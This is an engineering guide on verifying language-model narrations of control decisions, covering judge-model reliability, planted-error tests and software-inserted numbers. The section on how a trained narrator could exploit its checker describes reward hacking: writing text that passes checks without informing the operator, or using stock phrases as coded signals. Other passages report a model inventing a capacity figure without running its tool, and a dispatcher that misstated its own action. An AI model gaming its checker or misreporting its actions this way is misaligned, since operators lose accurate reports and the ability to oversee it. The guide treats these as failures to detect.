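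Eiband and colleagues tested the effect on software. Thirty people used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones (for example, that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and ten saw real explanations of how the app worked and how certain it was. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with real explanations. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. These results are only suggestive because each group had just ten people.

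Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger test in which 189 people chose the best age to start drawing a US state pension. They practised on ten problems with useful explanations, placebic ones or none, then solved ten more without help. If the best age was 70, for example, the placebic text only repeated that 70 would pay the most, while the useful text explained that a person with a long lifespan gains by waiting for larger monthly payments.

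In the test, people who had seen useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the group given placebic (empty) explanations and 2.87 for the group given none. Yet the useful and placebic groups were equally satisfied with the software agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in accuracy. The placebic group was, however, no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations.

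A generic narration of a control decision is a placebic explanation, meaning that it has the form of an explanation but doesn't give the reason for the decision. For example, "The controller adjusted the fan to maintain stable conditions" states a purpose that almost every controller has.

### Confidence without accuracy

Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates were more accurate when the doubt expressed in the explanations matched the model's internal probabilities.

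In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from an AI assistant. The researchers varied whether the reply was right and whether it came with an explanation, sources, both or neither.

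| Reply included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. When replies had explanations but no sources, people rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

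Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that benefit. This suggests that reviewers should have the log beside the narration, but those who trust the narrator may not look at the log. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less. The correlation was weak (−0.29) and doesn't show whether trust caused people to use the evidence less.

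### Lay participants and trained operators

Most of these participants were lay people, and trained operators may be harder to reassure. In the loan-approval task of *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust better matched the AI systems they used.

Expertise only partly protects against misplaced trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people with expertise in scoring sleep recordings gave an AI with explanations an average trust score of 8.8, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring and 7.3 for an AI without explanations. One participant had high trust but poor results.

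The lay experiments are therefore good evidence that empty explanations can reassure people, but a poor guide to how much they would reassure an operator. None involved control-room operators reading narrations. A plant can test its own operators by giving them records of known faults, half with narrations and half without, and counting how many faults they find in each half.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a similar test for explanations of trained policies. They plan to break controllers on purpose, for example by making a data-centre temperature sensor read 5 °C too high, and measure how much each kind of explanation helps a language model repair them. They have no results yet.

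### Narrations that hide a bad forecast

Explanatory text can also raise a language model's confidence without significantly improving its accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and in some cases a narration too. They judged the size of the forecast's error correctly 45.0% of the time without a narration, 47.9% with the correct one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. Neither narration made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, but average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without a narration to 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one.

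In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the forecasting program's inputs so that past consumption was too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges had to flag unreliable forecasts.

| Forecast inputs | Flagged without narration | Flagged with narration |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 30% | 15% |
| Normal | 5% | 1.7% |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the narrations gave false reassurance by making corrupted inputs sound sensible. But the judges also flagged fewer normal forecasts, so the narrations may have made them more likely to answer "reliable" regardless of the inputs. Either way, the judges missed 85% of the bad forecasts when they had a narration, compared with 70% when they didn't.

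### Judges that never see the record

If a judge model receives only the narration, its grade can depend only on the text. "The box was at 26.3 °C" may be true at 14:00 and false at 15:00, but the judge has no basis for grading the two cases differently.

Such a judge can still catch a text that contradicts itself or gets the physics backwards. But the temperatures in the specific but wrong narration of the heated box are consistent with each other, since 23.6 °C is 2.4 °C below 26.0 °C, so the judge can't tell from them that the narration is wrong. It can assess only plausibility, meaning whether the text sounds right.

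### Judges that see the raw data

A judge that has the data can check an explanation against it, but some models still do this badly. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 artificial time series, with questions such as whether a series has a spike or becomes more variable. For each series, a program wrote a correct explanation, a partly correct one with numbers shifted by up to 15%, and an incorrect one.

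The models wrote their own explanations, picked the best of three, and graded single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on each of the last two tasks.

| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the best of three | Graded one correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
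| Gemma-3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models grade explanations more reliably than they write them. But the comparison favors grading, because a guess is much more likely to succeed there. Correcting for guessing with the formula used in the matching test, (*a* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), lowers Qwen's grading score from 72% to 58%, still well above its 38% for writing. DeepSeek's grading score falls to 34%, only slightly above its 30% for writing, and Claude-3 Haiku's falls to about 3%, far below its 31% for writing. LLaMA graded worse than chance.

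Writing style may also have helped the judges. The incorrect explanations were wordy and hedged, while the correct ones followed a fixed template, so a judge could reject some incorrect explanations without checking any numbers.

The questions about variability are the closest to checking a claim that a temperature is "stable". No model answered more than 4% of them correctly, and only Qwen graded more than 57% correctly. Computing the spread of the readings is a safer way to check such a claim. These scores are a reason to test a current judge, but they don't estimate how well it would do, because all six models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

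### High agreement and missed errors

Suppose an expert finds errors in 20 of 200 narrations, and a judge model flags ten of those 20 and passes all the other narrations. The judge agrees with the expert on 190 narrations, or 95%, but misses half the errors. A judge that passed every narration without reading it would agree with the expert on 90%.

In general, if $e$ is the share of narrations with errors, $d$ the share of those that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of sound narrations that it flags by mistake, then

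$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e(1-d) - (1-e)f$$

Here $e$ = 0.1, $d$ = 0.5 and $f$ = 0, so agreement is 0.95. When errors are rare, $d$ has little effect on agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.64, which also does not directly show that half the errors were missed.

In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) studied narrations of what AI agents did while answering questions with tools such as web search. They report $d$ separately and call it *negative recall*, the share of human-flagged failures that the judge model, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, also flags.

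| Quality judged | Agreement | Failures flagged by the human | Also flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source report | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Completeness | 79% | 25 | 9 |
| Language | 84% | 16 | 7 |
| Overall quality | 67% | 33 | 11 |
| Faithfulness to the agent's log | 74% | 16 | 14 |

The judge with the highest agreement caught none of the three failures. That is too few to measure its ability, since a judge that catches half of all failures would miss all three one time in eight. For completeness and overall quality, where the results rest on more cases, the judge missed about two-thirds of the failures.

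In the last row, the judge detects a much larger share of failures but agrees with the human less often. For this test, the human compared each narration with the agent's log, while the judge received a structured report listing each step and the evidence for it. The judge caught 14 of 16 failures but flagged about 34 narrations, so around 20 were false alarms by the human's standard. A plant might accept this many false alarms if an expert can dismiss them quickly.

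The judge also rated the weakest narrations too highly. A model had written these directly from the log. The human approved 22% of them overall, while the judge approved 83%.

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, compared judge models with experts on 198 explanations of a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 voted on whether each explanation was sound. Their verdicts matched the experts' 76.3% of the time, but calling every explanation sound would have matched 74.7% of the time. They caught 66% of the unsound explanations and recognised only one of the 12 that experts had marked as vague or incomplete. A few correct, fluent statements were often enough to earn full marks for a text that was vague elsewhere, so judges like these would be unreliable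 at detecting generic narrations.

The evidence is better for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. In the time-series study by Chen and colleagues, where about half the claims were unsupported, a human disagreed with only about ten of the model's verdicts in the sample of 240. If the sample had the same split, the model could have missed at most about 8% of the unsupported claims. The same agreement rate would mean much less in a batch where nearly every claim was supported.

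### Preference for length and for a model's own text

Lukassen and colleagues note that judge models are known to be biased toward longer text and toward text from their own model family. They limited narrations to 200 words and had each of their two models judge texts written by both.

An engineer can test for the length bias by padding a narration with a few sentences that add no information and having the judge grade both versions. The padded version should not score higher.

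Testing for the other bias, a judge model's preference for its own text, requires two judges. Suppose model A gives its own narrations 4.5 out of 5 and model B's 4.0, while model B gives A's narrations 4.2 and its own 4.3. A scores its own text 0.5 points higher than B's, and B scores its own 0.1 points higher than A's, which suggests an average bias of 0.3 points. Averaged over both judges, A's narrations still score higher, at 4.35 compared with 4.15 for B's.

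A judge model isn't always wrong to give familiar text a higher score. Belouadah and colleagues found that judges sometimes rejected correct explanations over small differences in wording, such as "assists" instead of "increases" movement. This problem largely disappeared when the judge and the model that wrote the explanation came from the same family. Checking which claims a same-family judge and an outside judge disagree on can show whether the first is biased or the second has misread the text.

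### Planting errors to test a reviewer

The surest way to find out what a human expert or a judge model misses is to plant errors in known places.

1. Collect narrations that two people have checked against the record, claim by claim. Confirm the stated causes by rerunning the controller.
2. Plant one error in each of about half the narrations, using every error type that matters in the plant.
3. Shuffle the altered and unaltered narrations. Don't tell reviewers which ones are altered or how many there are.
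4. Give reviewers the same records, instructions and time as in a real review, and have them mark the faulty claim. Flagging a narration for the wrong reason doesn't count as a detection.
5. Report the detection rate for each error type, and the share of unaltered narrations that the reviewer flagged.

| Error type | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Copied value | The box was at 26.3 °C | The box was at 23.6 °C |
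| Ranking | Branch 2 gets the most coolant | Branch 3 gets the most coolant |
| Threshold | 28.9 °C is above the limit | 28.9 °C is within the limit |
| Direction | The controller cut the heater level | The controller raised the heater level |
| Cause | The fan came on because of the forecast | The fan came on because of the 0.3 °C error |
| Omission | The limit is 28.0 °C | Sentence deleted |
| Vagueness | Sunlight would heat the box to 28.9 °C | Conditions were expected to change |

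The altered texts should keep the length and tone of the originals, or the reviewer may notice a change in style instead of the error. Related numbers need to change together. If the temperature is changed to 23.6 °C but is still described as 0.3 °C above a setpoint of 26.0 °C, a reviewer can spot the error without opening the log. The change also has to exceed the accepted tolerance.

Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which caught half the errors, produces these results with 30 planted errors of each type:

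| Error type | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied value | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Threshold | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Cause | 3 of 30 | 10% |

The reviewer detects 50% of errors overall, but it is useful for finding errors in copied values and nearly useless for finding errors in causes. With 30 errors of a type, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so small differences between reviewers could easily be due to chance.

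Errors added on purpose can also be easier to find than real ones. When Belouadah and colleagues added errors to correct explanations, their judges' detection rate for unsound explanations rose from 66% (25 of 38) to 80% (76 of 95). The paper links the rise to a more balanced test set, but balance shouldn't affect a judge that grades each explanation separately. If the judges again caught 25 of the original 38, they caught 51 of the 57 new ones, or 89%. The added errors were probably easier to find, so plant staff should add real errors to the test set as they find them.

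### Dividing the work

Each reviewer should do only the parts of the check it does well. A judge model can split a narration into claims and link each one to a logged quantity. Ordinary code can then check the claimed values, rankings, limits and directions of change against the log, using the same tolerances every time. The code can't correctly check a claim that the model leaves out or links to the wrong sensor, so the planted-error test should cover both steps together.

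Vineis and colleagues used a similar arrangement to produce structured reports. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed what each step of an agent's log established and pointed to the supporting entries. Code rejected proposals without valid support and worked out the remaining labels. On a strict measure, the reports matched 82% of a human's reconstruction on average, compared with 6% when the same model filled in the whole report.

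Experts are most useful for checking causes, provided they have the results of controller reruns as well as the log. They should write down the cause before reading the narration, so that a fluent but false explanation can't influence them. They need to check both the flagged narrations and a random sample of those that passed the automatic checks, because only that sample can reveal what the checks miss. If an expert finds no errors in a sample of 100 passed narrations, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

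## Building a narrator that quotes the log correctly

An engineer can prevent many of the errors described so far by having ordinary software supply the values, do the arithmetic and print the numbers, so that the language model only chooses facts and connects them. The table lists five design choices in the order an engineer would make them.

| Design choice | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
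|---|---|---|
| Give the model units, limits, targets and the previous action | Guesses behind "raised", "safe" or "tolerable" | Copying and arithmetic errors |
| Compute differences and rankings in code | Wrong gaps, totals and orderings | Miscopied results |
| Let the model name a value and have software insert it | Miscopied and invented numbers | The wrong value in a sentence, or false words around it |
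| Check the finished text | Omissions, some false comparisons, empty adjectives | Anything the checker can't detect |
| Show a plain table when a check fails | Text with known faults reaching the operator | The operator gets numbers without an explanation |

### Supplying complete facts

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* describes an assistant for electricity control rooms, built on a model of the Greek transmission network. Its software gives the language model a numbered list of facts, each with a value and its variable, unit, time and source. The software leaves missing measurements as missing instead of replacing them with zeros. If fewer than half of the expected readings for a period have arrived, the operator gets a notice that the data is incomplete instead of an answer.

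For the heated box, the list would hold the setpoint, the limit and the previous heater level as well as the current readings. A value that nobody logged would get an entry too, such as "previous setpoint: not recorded".

### Doing the arithmetic in code

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, gave GPT-4o a textbook problem about three electrical loads. The model got the active power (900 W) and the apparent power (913.2 VA) right but gave the reactive power as 100 var. The correct value follows from the other two figures, since √(913.2² − 900²) = 154.7. GPT-4o gave the correct value when the prompt included two solved examples. GPT-4o is an old model, but one line of code would calculate the reactive power correctly every time.

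The Greek project measured how much such preparation helps. Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small open model, answered 44 numerical questions three times each. When it received software-computed summaries, such as maximums and counts of broken limits, 1 of its 132 drafts contained an unsupported quantity, compared with 9 when it received the raw data.

For a narrator, code should compute the gap to the setpoint and to each limit, the change in each part of the action, and any rankings or shares. It can also run the tests for "stable" and "balanced" described earlier and add each word to the list only if the data pass its test.

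### Letting software insert the numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, the source of our rounding rules, sets out a full procedure for getting numbers from a database to a screen:

1. Software fetches the data and turns each value into an entry with an identifier, a quantity, the thing it describes, a time, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its text. For each number, it writes a tag containing the identifier of an entry and the number to display.
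3. A verifier looks up the entry, converts the number to the same unit and compares the two under one of the matching rules described earlier. It can also accept another way of writing the same number, such as "3K" for 3,000.
4. The display puts a mark beside each number that passes and a warning beside each number that fails. Numbers without a tag get neither.

The program that draws the screen controls which numbers get a mark, so a model can't add one by typing a tick or the word "verified". In the paper's example, the database gives Philippine economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. A tagged "6%" gets a mark if the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, but an untagged "5.7%" doesn't, even though it is correct.

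The procedure therefore depends on how reliably the model tags its numbers. The paper also warns that users may think the mark guarantees the whole answer, when it applies only to the number.

The Greek control-room system goes further and bars the model from writing numbers. The model refers to facts as F1, F2 and so on, and software prints each value with its unit, variable and time. If a draft contains a typed number or an unknown reference, the software withholds the draft and prints the previous summary instead.

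In the main test, all 331 answers contained only supported numbers, after the software withheld 4 drafts. The result held for four open models with 12 to 35 billion parameters. It mostly shows that the software works as designed, because the model cannot show the operator a number of its own. Without the control layer, only 107 of 273 answers had fully supported numbers, but that comparison also removed the summaries and several other controls. The checks took about 12 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the language model.

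### A freer design and an invented limit

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), a system for studying whether a power network can accept a new generator or a large new load, gives the model more freedom. The model must take specific values from a simulation, but the model itself writes them into the text and adds engineering judgement, for example that a margin of −2.1% is relatively mild or that 50 MW is a lot for one point in the network.

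An operator often wants to know whether a number matters, which a list of values doesn't show. A strict rule about how to cite numbers also rejects sound text. When Mistral-Nemo worked from raw data in the Greek test, the software withheld 60 of 132 drafts. Nine of them contained an unsupported quantity, and the other 51 had only broken the citation rule.

Letting a model decide whether to run a tool also has risks. When someone asked Shamseldein's system for the largest load that one point in a test network could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without running the tool that calculates it. The verified limit was 3.9 MW, so an engineer who believed the answer could have approved a load more than 30 times the limit.

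Shamseldein responded with three defences:

- **Instructions** tell the model never to give a specific value for the network unless a simulation produced it or it is a published standard.
- **Routing** recognises questions about capacity before the model sees them and runs the calculation directly.
- **A scanner** searches the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no simulation tool ran while the system was preparing the answer, it adds a warning, unless nearby words show that the number is, for example, a published standard.

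The scanner does not trace individual numbers, so an answer gets no warning if the model runs one simulation and then invents a different value. It can also miss a number that is worded unusually.

It is unclear how much the routing and the scanner help. Shamseldein switched both off and asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 eight capacity questions each. Both models ran the tool every time and invented nothing, so the routing and the scanner would have had no errors to prevent. Eight clean answers are also weak evidence of safety, because a model that invented 30% of its answers would still give eight clean ones in a row about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

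A narrator can combine the two approaches by letting software print every number while the model chooses the words around them. Judgements such as "mild" or "substantial" should either come from thresholds the plant's engineers set or be labelled as the model's opinion.

### A dispatcher that misstated its own action

A system can also misdescribe an action it has just chosen. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a rural electricity grid run by three learned programs: a forecaster, a voltage estimator and a dispatcher. The dispatcher is a tiny language model with 0.83 million parameters. Every 15 minutes it sets how fast the batteries in six zones charge or discharge and how much renewable power to cut. It also outputs its prediction of the highest voltage and the total amount of power cut.

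Over 52 test days, the total in the dispatcher's output differed from the total implied by its action by more than the tolerance in 18 of about 5,000 steps (0.36%). The verifier, a neural network whose inputs include the difference between the two totals, flagged all 18. Halving the tolerance raises the rate to 1.32%, and doubling it lowers the rate to zero.

The verifier caught all 18 at a setting that also flags about 5% of sound claims, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms about the total over the same period. In operation it uses a stricter rule. It was much weaker on false statements that the researchers planted, scoring 0.58 on a detection measure where 1 is perfect.

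Software could add up the six numbers without a neural network and insert the total, so the dispatcher would never have to state it. This would not fix the roughly 37% of the dispatcher's faulty messages that resulted from a wrong forecast, because a total based on a wrong forecast is also wrong.

### Correct numbers in false sentences

In the sentence "The box was at 28.0 °C, above its limit of 26.3 °C," the model has swapped the temperature and the limit from the 14:00 record. A checker that only searches the record for each number would pass the sentence.

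*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a system in which detectors decide what caused an incident and a language model running locally explains it. One of six rules requires every number in the explanation to match a number in the facts, after rounding. The paper notes that this rule does not check whether the text uses each number in its proper role.

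Inserting values by name makes such swaps less likely, but a model can still pick the wrong name or request the wrong data. In the Greek test, the model made such mistakes in 11 of 310 runs on ordinary questions. For instance, it retrieved the forecast of generation when asked for the forecast of total load. Every number in these 11 answers passed the check because each one came from the database. The answers listed the variable, time and source of each value, so an attentive operator could have noticed the mistake.

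A better defence is to make each comparison a single fact. The list can include the phrase "28.9 °C by 14:10, which is 0.9 °C above the upper limit" instead of separate entries for "28.9 °C" and "28.0 °C". The model can leave this phrase out or put it in an odd place, but it can't turn "above" into "below".

Another weakness is that checking numbers can't assess text that has none. Rojas and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of numbers in a report that match the output of a trusted tool. "The controller maintained stable conditions" contains no numbers, so its share is 0 out of 0, which is undefined. A program that releases any text in which it finds no errors would release this sentence unchecked.

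The narrator therefore needs a separate check for coverage. If $Q$ is the set of required facts for the decision and $U$ is the set of facts that the draft uses, the software should release the draft only if

$$Q \subseteq U$$

Checking whether a narrator quotes the log correctly is easy when the model refers to facts by name. With free text, a program first has to find the claims, and it may miss most of them. The first claim finder in *Pitwall* (2026), a system that writes briefings on motor-racing strategy, searched for the phrasings of a fixed template. When a model wrote freely, it found at most two of the 4 to 15 claims in each text. A text could then score a perfect 1.00 because the one claim the program found was true. A language model used as the claim finder recovered 8 to 15 claims per text, and the scores then ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. A checker should always report how many claims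 it found alongside the share that passed.

### Falling back to a plain table

When a draft fails, the simplest response is to replace it with text generated by ordinary code. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* uses a fixed template whenever the model's text breaks any of the six rules or the model doesn't respond. The template satisfies all six rules, so every explanation that reaches an operator does too.

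For a controller, the fallback can be a table of the state, action, limits and forecast. The threshold for showing it can come from the rubric in the scoring section, so that the table appears whenever a safety-critical fact is wrong or missing.

An engineer may prefer to let the model try again before falling back to a table. This produces fewer tables but slightly more false text. Suppose 80% of drafts are sound, the checker catches faults in 15%, and it misses faults in the remaining 5%. Without a retry, the operator sees a faulty narration 5% of the time and a table 15% of the time. With one retry at the same rates, the operator sees a faulty narration 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 5.75% of the time and a table 0.15 × 15 = 2.25% of the time. That may be acceptable, but many retries would be unwise if the error messages lead the model to write text that passes the checker but is still wrong.

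The plant should also track which decisions end in a table. If most are unusual, operators are losing the explanations they need most.

### Training the model to name what influenced it

The measures so far leave the language model unchanged, but training can change what it tends to write. Training matters most when the language model is also the controller, because then no list of facts can contain the true reason for its decision.

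Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. They asked each model a question, inserted a word or a hint, and asked again. One example asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, to be helpful or to take credit. Adding the word "secretly" might change the answer. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is

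$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M = I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model therefore has to mention the insertion when it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would average only 0.5.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$, which started near zero. For inserted words it rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and for hints about the answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose to 0.664 and 0.607. If the errors were split evenly between false mentions and omissions, 0.664 would mean that the explanation was right about the hint 83% of the time. (The paper gives the same pair of figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for a different experiment, so one pair may be a copying mistake.)

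In that experiment, the researchers used examples to train the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but they still left the influence out of their explanations. A model that can detect an influence when asked may therefore still leave it out of an explanation to an operator.

The gains from reinforcement learning also carried over poorly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation for hints was only 0.178, and Qwen showed no transfer. Before training, the researchers determined which insertions mattered, and they did not update those labels, so they caution that part of the improvement may come from the models' answers shifting to fit the old labels.

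### Hiding the action from the explainer

A narrator that knows the action can give an empty explanation by restating it, as in "the controller turned on the fan because cooling was needed". *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by hiding the action during training, so the narrator writes its reasoning from the situation alone. After every sentence, another trained model estimates how easily a reader could infer the true action from the text, and the sentence earns a reward if it makes the action easier to infer.

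In a test based on the combat game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the right action from 76.4% of the explanations written by a trained Llama-3.1-8B. The figure was 58.2% with ordinary training on good examples and 72.2% with the strongest rival method. When the researchers masked every outright statement of the action, the score fell only to 74.3%, so most explanations contained more than the action itself.

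In a control room, the method can produce an explanation for the wrong action, because the model isn't given the real one. This is most likely when the controller does something unusual. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the stated facts are true. At 14:00, "The box is at 29 °C, so it needs the fan" would lead a reader to the right action and earn a reward, although the box was at 26.3 °C. An engineer could use the method to train a narrator on how a controller tends to behave, then give it the real action and check the facts it states in the usual way.

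### How a trained narrator could exploit its checker

Training can reinforce any text that gets a high reward, including text that passes the checker without informing the operator. If the checker matches numbers, the narrator can write few of them or add true but irrelevant ones. If the checker searches for a word, as Cheah and colleagues' did, the narrator can mention the operator's note without indicating that it had any effect. If the reward depends on guessing the action from the text, the narrator can use a stock phrase as a code for each action.

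Cheah and colleagues looked for two such tricks and found no significant increase in copying from the question. But explanations became shorter, especially when the model treated the insertion as unimportant. A shorter explanation is less likely to contain a false mention, so the score could improve while an operator loses useful context.

The team should keep one checker out of training and use it only for evaluation, ideally one that works differently from those used in training. During training, it should track the length of each text and its number of claims, because a rising score with fewer claims is a warning sign. People should also read a sample of the highest-scoring texts. *Pitwall* applies its check to the example texts used for training as well, so the model doesn't learn from false ones.

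### From the 14:00 record to a checked narration

The heated box shows how the parts fit together. At 14:00 the controller cuts the heater and starts the fan. Software collects the record, does the arithmetic and runs the controller again without the sunlight. Such reruns took a fraction of a second in the greenhouse study, so the software can do one for every decision. The software then prepares these phrases:

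| Name | Text that the software will insert |
|---|---|
| box | the box was at 26.3 °C, 0.3 °C above its setpoint of 26.0 °C |
| sun | direct sunlight, forecast from 14:03, |
| peak | would have heated the box to 28.9 °C by 14:10, 0.9 °C above its upper limit of 28.0 °C |
| action | cut the heater from 0.30 to 0 and switched on the fan |
| rerun | without the sunlight, it would have set the heater to 0.25 and left the fan off |

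All five are required. The list also marks sunlight as the cause of the fan starting, because the rerun confirmed it. The model may write connecting words but no numbers. Suppose its first draft is:

> At 14:00 {box}, so the controller {action} to restore optimal conditions.

The time is a typed number, which breaks the rule. The draft also leaves out three required phrases, uses "optimal" without a test to support it, and gives the 0.3 °C error as the cause. The software rejects the draft, adds a "time" phrase to the list, returns the faults to the model and allows one more attempt:

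> At {time} {box}. The forecast showed that {sun} {peak}, so the controller {action}. A second run of the controller showed that {rerun}.

This draft passes, and the operator reads:

> At 14:00 the box was at 26.3 °C, 0.3 °C above its setpoint of 26.0 °C. According to the forecast, direct sunlight from 14:03 would have heated the box to 28.9 °C by 14:10, 0.9 °C above its upper limit of 28.0 °C, so the controller cut the heater from 0.30 to 0 and switched on the fan. When the controller was run again without the sunlight, it set the heater to 0.25 and left the fan off.

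The text is a little clumsy ("the forecast showed that direct sunlight, forecast from 14:03"), as text with inserted phrases often is. It contains all eight facts from the scoring example, including the cause. If the second attempt had failed, the operator would have seen the record as a table.

A fixed template could have produced nearly the same paragraph, and it would be the better choice for a box with one heater and one fan. A language model is more useful in a plant with dozens of valves and forecasts, where it can pick out the few facts that matter and answer an operator's follow-up questions. But it also has more chances to pick the wrong facts there, so software and reruns should still supply the list of required facts.

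Finally, the software stores the record, the phrases, both drafts and the check results. An auditor who asks months later why the fan came on can then trace every number in the narration to its source.
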